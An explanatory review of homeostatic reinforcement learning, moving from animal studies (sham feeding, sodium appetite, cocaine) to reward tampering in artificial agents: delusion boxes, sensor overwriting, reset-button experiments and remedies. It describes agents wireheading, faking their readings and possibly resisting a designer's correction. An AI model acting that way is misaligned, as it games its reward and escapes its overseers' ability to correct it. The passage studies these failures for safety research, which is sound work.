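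Keramati and Gutkin warn that reward seeking keeps the body stable only while K̂ is an unbiased estimate of K (correct on average). Even an unbiased estimate is not quite enough when drive is a curved function of the deficit. For example, if drive is the square of the deficit, random errors in K̂ reduce the average reward by their variance, so an animal with a noisy but unbiased sense of taste would stop eating slightly early.

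Mice that cannot taste sweetness still come to prefer sugar, so K̂ cannot come from the mouth and nose alone. The gut must contribute to the estimate, or at least correct it within minutes.

### Water by mouth and water by tube

Keramati and Gutkin tested the idea against an experiment that McFarland published in 1969. Thirsty birds learned to peck a green key for water to drink. McFarland then disconnected the green key and introduced a yellow one. Pecking the yellow key gave one group water by mouth and sent the same amount into the stomachs of the other group through a fistula.

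Both groups gradually stopped pecking the green key. The birds that could drink soon switched to the yellow key, then pecked it less as their thirst eased. The birds with the fistula never switched to the yellow key, although pecking it would have relieved their thirst.

In the simulation, agents learned how much water to expect from each key. K̂ equaled K for water that they drank and zero for water that entered the stomach directly. The agents behaved like the birds, but this follows almost directly from setting K̂ to zero, so the simulation does not explain why the birds failed to learn from water in the stomach.

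McFarland also varied how much of the water came by each route and found that the birds stopped after the same total amount. The model reproduces this too. An agent that receives half of each unit by mouth and half by tube learns to expect only half a unit per peck, so it pecks more slowly, but it still stops at the setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals should reach satiety sooner if they get a larger share of their water by mouth.

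In the model, water changes H as soon as it arrives, and this change ends the drinking. Real animals usually stop before their blood has recovered, using signals from the mouth and gut. The model therefore separates a drink's true effect from its estimated effect when calculating reward, but not when determining when the agent stops drinking.

### Real bites and sham bites

The difference between K and K̂ matters most when K is zero. Suppose an animal has one need, energy, and is 10 units short of it. Its drive is the square of its deficit (n = 4 and m = 2). Each bite tastes as if it will supply 2 units. Real food does supply them, but sham food drains away and supplies none.

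| Bite | Deficit before a real bite | Reward | Deficit before a sham bite | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 36 | 10 | 36 |
| 2 | 8 | 28 | 10 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 20 | 10 | 36 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 36 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 36 |
| 6 | 0 | −4 | 10 | 36 |

The five real bites give a total reward of 100, equal to the starting drive, and a sixth would overshoot the setpoint and give a reward of −4. Each sham bite gives 36 for as long as the animal keeps eating, so the total passes 100 at the third bite and has no limit. The total for real food is limited because each bite begins at the drive that the previous bite was expected to leave, so the drives in between cancel in the sum. They do not cancel with sham food, because each sham bite leaves the drive unchanged.

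Discounting does not restore the limit of 100. If γ is 0.9 per bite, the real meal is worth about 89 and an endless sham meal is worth 360. An agent that knew this and planned ahead would choose the sham food, because staying hungry keeps every bite rewarding. It could avoid this mistake by taking its reward from the actual change in its nutritional state, as the simulated animals do in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*. Sham food would then give it no reward, but an animal that learned this way would have to wait for digestion to be rewarded for real food.

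The model does much better with food that supplies less than its taste suggests. If each bite tastes like 2 units but supplies 1, the animal eats nine bites instead of five and finishes only 1 unit short of its setpoint. The wrong estimate inflates its total reward to 180, but its deficit still shrinks until another bite would bring no reward. This works only if the animal knows its true deficit at every bite.

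### Learning the value of a salty taste

In the worked example, K̂ stays at 2 however often the food fails to deliver. Later versions of the model let the agent learn from the difference. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, update the estimate after each drink:

new K̂ = K̂ + ε(K − K̂)

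Here ε is the learning rate. The paper applies this learning rule to rats that are short of sodium, which eagerly drink strong salt solutions they would normally avoid. Lithium chloride stimulates the same taste fibres as sodium chloride but supplies no sodium, so it acts like a sham food. Potassium chloride does not stimulate these fibres.

When simulated agents could choose between sodium and potassium, they learned the true value of the sodium taste and almost stopped choosing potassium. When they could choose between sodium and lithium, they drank the two about equally. Because half of their salty drinks contained no sodium, their estimate K̂ settled at about half the true value, and they took longer to make up their deficit. When they had only lithium, K̂ fell almost to zero and they largely stopped drinking.

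Real rats also drink sodium and lithium about equally in a ten-minute test, and both salts trigger dopamine release, whereas potassium does not. Duriez and colleagues fitted the model to the rats' low preference for potassium, and it then reproduced the dopamine responses. The model's equal preference for sodium and lithium is weaker support, because they gave the two salts the same K̂ from the start. Their prediction that rats will abandon lithium when they have nothing else still needs an experiment, which is complicated by lithium making rats ill.

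Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022), in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, used the same learning rule to simulate an experiment on sodium-deprived mice. Salt water put into the stomach beforehand did not reduce how much the mice drank, but a strong salty taste during the test did. In the simulation, the constant taste rewarded an agent even when it did nothing, so drinking was hardly better than waiting. The taste might instead have made the mice feel less short of salt. The model cannot represent this because it gives the agent a correct reading of its sodium level. Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that their model also ignores the different speeds of signals from the mouth, gut and blood.

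### Why sham-fed rats eat more with practice

Neither version of K̂ can explain sham feeding. If K̂ is fixed, a rat should eat without stopping from its first sham meal. If the rat learns K̂, the taste should lose its value as the food keeps draining away, until the rat gives up, as the simulated agents do with lithium. Real rats eat a limited amount at first, then more in later tests, and remain eager for the food.

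Keramati and Gutkin's model doesn't include the rat's estimate of its own deficit, because it assumes that the agent always knows H exactly. They suggested that future versions should allow for noisy readings, which might help to explain anorexia nervosa. Suppose instead that a rat estimates its deficit and lowers the estimate a little with every mouthful it tastes, before its gut or blood has confirmed the change. In the worked example, a rat that subtracts 2 units per bite would stop after five sham bites, as it would with real food. Because no nutrients follow, it would learn to subtract less.

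| Units subtracted per bite | Sham bites before the rat stops |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 18 |
| 0 | No limit |

This accounts for the growth in sham feeding that conditioned satiety is meant to explain. It also fits the finding that real meals between sham tests prevent the growth, since those meals would teach the rat to subtract the full amount again. Thirst neurons seem to behave similarly, since sham drinking quietens them less with repetition.

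But for the rat to remain eager, K̂ must fall much more slowly than the amount it subtracts. The brain would have to learn how rewarding a taste is separately from how filling it is. An inborn liking for sweetness might keep K̂ high, which would also explain why rats keep drinking saccharin for weeks. The calculation still overstates how much experienced rats eat, because their intake levels off.

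### A bonus for pleasant food

The editors' main objection was that people and animals often do things that disturb homeostasis, such as overeating and taking drugs. Keramati and Gutkin responded by adding simulations of overeating. These give very palatable food a fixed bonus, T, that does not depend on need:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

In the worked example, a bonus of 8 per bite would make the sixth bite worth 4 instead of −4, so the animal would eat it and finish 2 units above its setpoint. When drive is the squared deficit, the bonus has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T / (2K), or as a sensor that reads the internal state too low by that amount. As with the thermostat, an observer could not distinguish the three from behaviour alone.

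Raising K̂ would not produce this overeating, because an animal with a squared drive stops eating once its deficit is less than half of what the next bite seems to supply. A food that seems richer therefore makes it stop sooner.

The bonus also removes the limit on total reward, even when K̂ is exactly right. Each bite adds T to the total, so an agent that could easily burn off its food would gain reward by doing so and eating again.

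Real palatability probably isn't constant. Bedard's (1989) thesis on sham feeding cites a proposal by Grill and Berridge that it depends on the food's sensory properties, what the animal has learned about its after-effects, and the animal's internal state. Diet can change it too. *In defense of pleasure* describes an experiment in which people of healthy weight ate a snack every day for eight weeks. Those whose snack was high in fat and sugar came to like a low-fat food less, although they gained no more weight than people given a snack with the same calories but less fat and sugar. The article attributes this drop in liking partly to the weaker gut signals that such diets cause.

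Pleasure may not cause overeating on fatty diets. Simpson, Senior and colleagues (2025), in *Dietary macronutrient content and energy intake in the mouse*, reanalysed two large studies that had reached opposite conclusions. One attributed the overeating to the pleasantness of fat, and the other concluded that mice on fatty diets eat more to make up for diluted protein and carbohydrate. The data from the two studies agreed closely, and neither study was designed to measure pleasure.

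### Cocaine and a rising setpoint

The model in *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) has a movable setpoint and no bonus. Cocaine quickly raises a regulated variable in the brain, probably related to dopamine activity, bringing it closer to its setpoint. Each dose also raises the setpoint slightly, and the setpoint slowly falls again during abstinence.

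The model explains why rats that can give themselves cocaine for one hour a day keep their intake steady, while rats that can do so for six hours gradually increase theirs until it is 200% higher. In the model, 23 hours without the drug are enough for the setpoint to recover, but 18 are not. Holding the variable at a higher level also takes more cocaine, because the body clears more of the drug per hour at higher concentrations.

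One of the *eLife* referees doubted that the theory could be proved wrong and thought its results came from adjusting free parameters. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin listed several predictions, including a short burst of responses when the dose is suddenly reduced. Their agent keeps the variable as close as possible to the setpoint, so when doses are large it lets the variable fall well below the setpoint before taking another. If the dose then shrinks, the agent has to take several quickly to get back near the setpoint. Older models, in which the animal responds as soon as the variable drops below a threshold, predict a higher steady rate but no burst.

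Keramati and colleagues tested this in 21 rats by cutting the dose from 1 to 0.125 milligrams after an hour. As they had predicted, the first two intervals between doses after the cut were shorter than the later, steadier ones. They also used a single set of parameters for all their cocaine simulations, which partly answers the complaint about fitting. The shorter intervals support the idea that rats aim for a setpoint, but they don't show that the setpoint rises with use.

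More recent evidence casts doubt on that part of the theory. According to *The traps of adaptation*, setpoint models treat drug tolerance as a result of the higher setpoint. Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026) found in *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration* that rats took more cocaine because the drug and its cues became more attractive (incentive salience), not because of tolerance. They studied the drug's effects partly by tracking the rats' movements, so they could have missed a change in setpoint that did not affect movement.

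*Addiction as a computational process gone awry* (2004) explains addiction without a setpoint. In ordinary learning, dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expects and the one it gets, which shrinks to zero as the animal learns. The model adds a burst of dopamine from the drug that learning cannot cancel, so the animal values the drug more each time. Sham food in the worked example has a milder effect, because an animal can learn to expect its reward of 36 per bite, after which the food stops gaining value.

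Sham food misleads the agent into overestimating what a bite will do to its body. In the cocaine model, the agent's estimate can be accurate, because the drug does raise the regulated variable by the expected amount. But that variable is itself a proxy, and the drug raises it chemically without meeting any of the needs that dopamine normally helps an animal satisfy.

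## When an artificial homeostatic agent gains by altering its own sensors

Cocaine raises a variable in the brain that normally rises when an animal does something useful. A machine with built-in needs could make the same kind of change more directly, because its needs may be stored as numbers that its own actions can change. Yoshida and colleagues propose homeostatic reward as a basis for future AI and autonomous robots. Such a robot might get reward by charging its battery or by changing the number that records the charge.

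Researchers call the second strategy wireheading, after James Olds and Peter Milner's 1954 experiments, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted electrodes. The rats pressed so persistently that they neglected food and sleep. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines wireheading as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of pursuing what the reward is meant to encourage. Other kinds of reward hacking resemble proxy exploitation, because the measurement still works as designed. Designers can reduce these by specifying rewards better, but that does not help if the agent controls the measurement.

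### Changing the formula or its input

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, classify tampering by where the agent interferes. The reward function is the program that turns information about the world into a number, and reward function tampering changes that program or its output. They put Olds and Milner's rats in this category, along with a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through moves in the game. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

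In input tampering, an agent falsifies the information that a program receives but leaves the program unchanged. For example, a hypothetical self-driving car discovers a fault in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. Turning a camera also changes an agent's observations, but the agent tampers only when it changes the relationship between the world and its observations beyond the range the designer intended. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world in which an agent gets reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping pictures to its lens, and it gets the most reward by covering its view with them and then walking to the goal area.

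In a homeostatic agent, the reward function is the drive formula with its setpoints, and the input is the list of sensor readings. An agent tampers with the function if it lowers its setpoint to match an empty battery, and with the input if it overwrites the battery reading. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, classifies a button that resets an agent's needs as input tampering for this reason. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) defines reward as the *perceived* reduction of deviations from the setpoint, which makes its dependence on a sensor explicit.

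An agent can gain more by rewriting its reward function than by falsifying its sensor readings, because the drive formula still limits the total reward from false readings. A rewritten function can return any amount of reward, again and again.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what different agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that can falsify their observations. At each step the agent sends the box a program, which the box applies to incoming observations before passing them to the agent. The agents are idealised learners that consider every computable world consistent with their experience. No computer could run them, but they show what each objective favours when computing power is unlimited.

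| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward received | Yes, to report maximum reward at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match a goal | Yes, to produce those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about the world | Not consistently, because the box hides the world |
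| Survival-seeking | Time with its own code unchanged | No, except in unusual environments |

The reward-seeking agent may try to use the box even if it is unsure that the box exists. Suppose it gives the box a probability P of existing, the maximum reward is 1 per step, and honest behaviour earns an average of r per step in a world with a box. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes that honest behaviour earns the maximum in every world without a box. The agent therefore tries to use the box once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r). If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

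Ring and Orseau's survival-seeking agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its code is the same as it was at the start. They argue informally that it will not use the delusion box, which would let it alter its own observations, because the box cannot provide the information it needs about threats to its code. The exception is a world that alters the agent's code unless the agent uses the box.

The result also depends on the agent in Ring and Orseau's model learning the state of its code through a channel that bypasses the box. A robot learns its battery level from a sensor, and if it could falsify the sensor's readings, it could fake a charged battery as easily as it could fake success at any other objective. A survival objective therefore helps only if the agent cannot alter its evidence of survival.

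### The most that tampering can earn

In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the discounted total reward is the starting drive minus a share of the drive remaining at each later step. For an agent with a sensor, drive is the value its readings imply. Drive is never negative, so the total cannot exceed the starting drive. Metoyer points out that this limit also holds for an agent that tampers with its sensor, because a false reading of zero drive is still a possible value.

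In this example, an agent's drive is the square of its energy deficit. It starts 10 units short, so its initial drive is 100. It uses 1 unit of energy per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The table compares three plans. In the last column, the reward comes from the true deficit instead of the sensor reading.

| Plan | Total from readings | Total from the true deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the reading at the setpoint and never eat | 100 | −390 |
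| Eat a full meal at once, then eat every second step, so that the deficit swings between 0 and 1 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Cut the deficit by 2 per step until it is gone, then eat every second step | 88.5 | 88.5 |

The tampering agent gains only about half a unit more than an agent that can eat a full meal at once, while the tampering agent's real deficit grows without limit. The −390 figure assumes that the tampering agent never dies. If the agent that doesn't tamper can eat only slowly, the gain from tampering is 11.5 units, because the false reading lowers the sensed deficit immediately.

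A low ceiling on reward limits what an agent can gain by tampering with its sensors, but it does not make leaving them alone the better plan. An agent that always chooses the highest total reward will tamper even for a gain of half a unit. After that, it gains nothing by eating because the reading stays at the setpoint either way, so it would stop eating if effort reduced its reward even slightly.

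The amount an agent can gain by altering its sensors is limited because the reading at the end of one step is also the reading at the start of the next. This was not true of sham food in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

### Death costs nothing unless the designer penalises it

If an agent starves when its deficit reaches 40, the one that locked its sensor reading will die after 30 steps. It received all its reward at the first step and none afterward, so dying does not reduce its total reward.

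Even an agent that does not alter its sensors has little incentive to stay alive once it is full. From a deficit of 0, a future of getting slightly hungry and then eating is worth about −0.5 after discounting, while dying at that point is worth 0.

A homeostatic agent with a false reading has no continuing reward to protect, but Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent gets the maximum reward at every step that it controls the box, so it loses a great deal if something destroys it. Ring and Orseau show that, under simplified conditions, the best such agent behaves exactly like the survival-seeking agent, apart from giving itself the false reward. It still receives true information alongside that reward and uses it to avoid danger.

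The designer could subtract a penalty at death, which would deter tampering only if it outweighed the gain after discounting. With γ at 0.9, discounting reduces a penalty at 30 steps to 4.7% of its size, so it would have to exceed 10 units to deter the agent that eats a full meal and 245 to deter the slow eater. If starvation took 100 steps, even the smaller gain would require a penalty of about 16,000.

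A sufficient penalty would keep the agent alive but not necessarily healthy. If the agent had another source of information about its energy, it could hold constant the reading that determines its reward and eat just enough to keep its deficit below 40. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent gains less from tampering when it needs the same observations to decide what to do, because tampering would corrupt them. Giving the reward function its own sensor removes that deterrent.

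*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* describes another possible deterrent, which it calls vulnerability, meaning that an agent in poor condition is less able to look after itself. This would discourage tampering if the agent had to keep working to maintain the false reading, as an animal has to keep obtaining a drug, but a permanent change to the sensor would require no further work.

### Removing the gain

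One remedy is to calculate reward from the agent's estimate of the true state. Bill Hibbard proposed this in 2012, and Everitt and colleagues call it belief-based reward. A robot that overwrites its battery reading after driving all day could infer from its memory that the battery is still low, so the false reading would bring no reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that this requires an accurate model of the environment, but argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems. For example, it may shoot itself while drying its hair because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

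But an agent could be good at avoiding pistols and still have a poor model of its battery. Its observations also have to reveal the true state at least sometimes, or nothing will correct the estimate, and the reward function must interpret the estimate correctly. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a model that represents 90% confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1). If retraining reversed the order of the numbers, an unchanged reward function would start to reward the opposite behaviour.

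For a homeostatic agent, the reward should be the difference between successive estimates, which keeps total reward limited. A model that overestimates a food's nutritional value could still mislead the agent, as a sweet taste misleads a rat, but the agent could not gain unlimited reward from the error.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, developed a remedy for agents that do not know their goal in advance. The agent treats reward as evidence about which outcomes are valuable and tries to bring about those outcomes. This is not enough on its own, because the agent also treats a false reward as evidence. They proved that such an agent would value each action exactly as an ordinary reward-seeking agent does.

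Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to actions that pass a consistency test. For every state an action might lead to, the agent predicts the reward in two ways, from its model of what its sensor will report and from its beliefs about how valuable the state is. The two predictions must match. Suppose a chess program could rig its sensor to report a win. Its sensor model would predict a reward of 1 with certainty. If the program did not yet know which positions win, its beliefs might give equal probability to a win, a draw and a loss, and so predict a reward of 1 with probability one-third. The mismatch rules the action out. They proved that, under this restriction, the agent can evaluate actions by the expected value of the state alone, without using the received reward.

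The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter say that how to build such beliefs robustly is an open problem. The designer of a homeostatic agent already knows the goal, so learning it matters less. But a similar test could rule out actions after which the sensor would show more energy than the agent's model of its body predicts.

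These remedies deal with false inputs, but an agent could also gain by changing its setpoints. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent evaluate future outcomes with its present reward function. It would then gain nothing by lowering its battery setpoint, because it would judge the resulting low charge by the old setpoint. Such an agent might also resist a legitimate correction by its designer, unless it plans as if its reward function will never change.

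Designers can also put the sensor out of the agent's reach. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. Extra sensors help if the agent would have to falsify each one separately. They help much less if all the readings pass through one computer, because one change there would corrupt them all. Errors that the agent causes can be perfectly correlated, unlike the partly independent errors in signals from taste, stomach stretch and gut hormones.

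The simplest remedy is to penalize tampering. Because the ceiling keeps the gain small, the penalty can be small. Metoyer calculated the best possible behaviour in a small grid world, where an agent with needs also had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A button that reset its needs added only 0.012 to its total reward when its needs grew slowly and 0.048 when they grew faster. The best plan no longer included the button once the penalty per press exceeded 0.0114 in the slower case or 0.035 in the faster one. Tampering in that world was a single, labelled action, but a real robot might find ways to change a reading that nobody had thought to penalize. A designer who could detect all of them could discard the false readings instead of penalizing the robot.

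### Agents that have never tried it

An agent that learns purely by trial and error will not value tampering until it has tried it. Ring and Orseau assume their agents have already explored enough to know about the delusion box. An agent that never finds its sensor's weakness might behave well for its whole life.

This is weak protection for an agent that can plan. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated an agent searching a maze for a dispenser of reward. One tile in the maze would alter the agent so that everything it observed gave maximum reward. The agent planned six steps ahead, and once the tile came within that range, it stopped searching, went straight there, and did nothing useful afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an advanced AI could reason that tampering is possible, even if it had no chance to tamper during training, and could come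 to see its past rewards as the output of a mechanism it can change.

Inexperience also protects a trial-and-error learner only until it first tampers with its sensor by accident. In the worked example, tampering with the reading earns 100 units at once, whereas a first bite that cuts the deficit from 10 to 8 earns 36. Although the best plans differ little in value, a learner first notices the large difference in immediate reward.

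### Selection and proxy failure

A second reply is that evolution has solved the problem in animals. An animal that could satisfy its hunger without eating would die and leave few descendants, so the animals alive today should have signals that are hard to fake.

*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of when proxies fail. Its main example comes from Hanoi in 1902, when the colonial government paid a bounty for rat tails. People cut off tails and let the rats go, and some bred rats for the money. In the theory, a regulator with a goal (fewer rats) rewards or selects agents by a proxy (tails), usually because it cannot observe the goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action. Pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and they can raise it without serving the goal.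 The proxy then fails unless something constrains this pressure.

Selection on the regulator is one such constraint. A company whose internal targets drift too far from profit may go bankrupt, and a peacock whose tail grows too large will not survive. But selection can be weak, and it cannot prepare an animal for every chemical it might encounter, which is how John and colleagues explain drug addiction.

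In one of the twenty commentaries that accompanied the article, Pernu pointed out that addiction is a success for the dopamine system. John and colleagues agreed that failure exists only relative to a chosen goal. In their view, artificial sweeteners undermine the original function of taste but serve people who want sweetness without calories.

In their response to the commentaries, they also distinguished open failure, in which a proxy was poor from the start, from closed failure, in which pursuing the proxy makes it worse. A battery gauge that has always read too high is an example of open failure, while a gauge that the agent has overwritten is an example of closed failure. Relying more heavily on the overwritten gauge only increases the agent's reward for overwriting it.

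Natural selection protects animals against sensor tampering because it acts on whether their bodies survive, regardless of their sensor readings. Designers also select agents, but they may do so by recorded reward. In the worked example, the starving agent would record a reward of 100 and the well-fed one 99.5, so the designer would keep the starving agent.

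## Experiments in which artificial agents could reset their own needs

In theory, an agent with homeostatic reward gains little by resetting its own needs, because its total reward can never exceed the drive it started with. Metoyer tested whether this limit keeps a learning algorithm from relying on resets in practice by training agents in small simulated worlds and giving some of them a button that set every need to zero. The agents with the button almost never completed their task, although doing so would have earned them about twice as much reward.

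### Three needs and a reset button

Metoyer used two puzzles from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds for testing reinforcement learning. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent sees only a 7 by 7 patch of squares. Finishing a puzzle earns a task reward of up to 1, which shrinks as the agent takes longer, and failing earns nothing.

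The agent also has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and rises slightly with every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, and picking something up or opening a door resets the matching need to zero. Drive is the sum of the squared needs, so it starts at 0.75. The agent's reward is the fall in drive plus any task reward. Picking up the key early gives a reward of about 0.25, so the needs guide the agent through the steps of the puzzle.

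One of the agent's seven actions normally does nothing. In some runs Metoyer made it a reset action, and the agent earned the full 0.75 if it took that action at the start.

The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that shifts an agent's behaviour in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. PPO often rescales the differences between actual and expected results within each small batch of experience, and Metoyer ran it with and without this rescaling. Each setting had 20 runs of two million steps. A run counted as solved if the agent's success rate on the puzzle averaged at least 90% over the last tenth of training.

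| Puzzle | Rise in each need per step | Rescaling | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved 71 of 80 runs without the button and 2 of 80 with it.

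With rescaling on, agents that had no needs and learned only from the task reward solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Slowly growing needs therefore helped when the agent could not reset them and hurt when it could. In KeyCorridor, the agents without needs succeeded in all 20 runs. With rescaling off, these agents never solved DoorKey, so in those runs the button could not have made things worse than having no needs.

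### The best plan still solves the puzzle

An agent that never finishes the puzzle can earn at most 0.75, however often it presses the button. To measure how much an agent could earn by finishing, Metoyer computed the shortest solution for each of 200 layouts of each puzzle and replayed it with one or two button presses added. The best of these plans earned at least 1.46 on every layout. The trained agents earned 0.69 to 0.72 on the DoorKey layouts.

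The reward therefore favoured pressing once or twice and then solving the puzzle, but PPO failed to find this behaviour. Theoretical work on tampering is mostly about what an ideal agent would do, and an ideal agent would have been harmless here. However, Metoyer's calculation is for an agent that knows the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only part of it. Agents with the same limited view still usually solved the puzzles when they had no button.

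The agents did not press compulsively either, unlike the rats in Olds and Milner's experiments. Their choices among the seven actions were close to random. They pressed on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and 19% to 27% when needs grew faster, compared with the 14% expected from random choice.

### A possible explanation

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which keeps its needs close to zero. It should therefore collect most of the available 0.75 before it has learned anything, and the trained agents did collect 93 to 96% of it. The agent then mostly has to learn when to press from its needs. Presses bring frequent, immediate rewards, but a random agent rarely reaches the goal, so the rewards from presses may outweigh those from the occasional success in a rescaled batch.

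The training records fit this account. All but one of the 80 runs with the button reached the goal at least once, typically within about the first 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only seven had begun to succeed regularly before declining, and the other 70 had never learned the task. The effect of rescaling remains unclear because, with rescaling off, even agents without needs failed.

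Pressing the button also removes the guidance that the needs provide. Seven steps after a press, a slowly growing need has reached only about 0.04, so picking up the key earns a reward of about 0.002 instead of 0.25. The agents with the button picked up the key in 73 to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14 to 17%. This loss of guidance would explain why the needs stopped helping, but not why these agents did worse than agents with no needs.

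### Charging for each press

Metoyer then subtracted a fixed price from the reward for every press, using DoorKey with slowly growing needs and rescaling on.

| Price per press | Runs solved | Steps spent pressing (median) | Average success rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 0.82 |
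| No button | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 0.90 |

Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so the change could have happened anywhere in that range. The range includes the penalty at which the best plan in the small grid world no longer used the button.

The total penalty for careless pressing may matter more than the penalty for the first press. When each press carried a penalty of 0.01, the agents pressed about 27 times per episode and lost 0.27, which still left a net gain from the 0.75. At 0.1 per press, the same number of presses would lose them 2.7. A high enough penalty makes acting at random a net loss, so the agent has a reason to learn something else. But the penalty slowed learning even when it worked, since agents that lost 0.1 per press took longer to succeed than agents that had no button.

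### Dropping the key to pick it up again

Some agents without the button repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved a need. This is proxy exploitation, since the event detector worked as designed. In DoorKey with rescaling on, the behavior appeared in none of the 20 runs when needs rose by 1/160 per step, in 9 of 20 at 1/40 and in 18 of 20 at 1/30.

The trick lost the agents reward overall. Agents trained at a still faster rate of 1/20 ended each episode with a reward of between −1.54 and −1.27 from their needs, because the other two needs stayed near their maximum while the agents handled the key. The trick disappeared when Metoyer turned rescaling off. In KeyCorridor, agents repeated pick-ups early in training, but almost all of the agents later stopped.

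### Failed predictions and limits

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each main round of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, nine of which failed. A formula for how often agents would drop and regrab the key failed. Metoyer also wrongly predicted that this habit would persist in KeyCorridor, that it would increase with the size of the bonus, and that agents fell into it because they had not yet found the goal. Contrary to another prediction, needs that kept growing did not speed up learning. Metoyer also wrongly expected agents to keep pressing despite a penalty of 0.1, and only about 3 of 20 runs to be solved under that penalty.

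Another failed prediction changed the explanation of the main result. Metoyer had expected at least a fifth of the failing agents to learn part of the task and then lose that ability as they turned to pressing the button, but only 9% did. The other two failed predictions concerned a control that rewarded each event only once and the effect of rescaling on how often agents pressed the button.

The experiments cover two puzzles and essentially one configuration of one algorithm, PPO. Metoyer did not test different values of the PPO setting that rewards varied behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents that stayed almost random. The program that detected events missed door openings during the first episode in each of the 16 parallel copies of the world, and any pick-up or door opening on an episode's last step. Nobody can check when Metoyer settled on the predictions, because the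 recorded times are self-reported.

The needs are only numbers that the agent reads. No separate body goes hungry when the agent presses the button, so experimenters cannot change the true state and check whether the reading follows. Someone could even describe the button as a meal that satisfies the needs completely. The only harm that appears from pressing it is that puzzles go unsolved. The experiment shows how a resettable reward affects learning, but not whether an agent would let its own body deteriorate.

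### Drives chosen by an automatic search

Metoyer designed the three needs by hand. A process that selects drives for their usefulness, as evolution does, might find safer ones. The follow-up, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), tested this possibility with a repaired event detector and predictions fixed in a public, timestamped record.

Each candidate drive had four needs, relieved by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or changing the state of a door or box. The search adjusted how much each need counted, how far an event relieved it and how fast it grew back. CMA-ES drew new candidates from around the best earlier ones, and a second method drew them at random. The two methods used 1,560 training runs in total, none with a reset button. Metoyer then retrained agents on DoorKey with the drive from CMA-ES. Their success rate, averaged over training,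 was 83% without the button and 14% with it, which was worse than that of agents with no needs.

The searched drive was useful where agents could not reset it. On a harder version of KeyCorridor that the search had never used, it beat the task reward alone, but agents with it solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs. Agents with the hand-designed needs, which had events tailored to that puzzle, solved it in all 20. The search favoured drives that helped agents learn, but it included no reset button, so it could not select against drives that were vulnerable to resetting.

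### Earlier agents with a drug or a television

An earlier study, *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018), trained agents with misleading rewards by adding a "drug" to the video game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. An ordinary seed gave 20 points and lengthened the snake by one square. In the strongest condition, the drug gave a quick 120 points but lengthened the snake by eight squares, which made the game harder.

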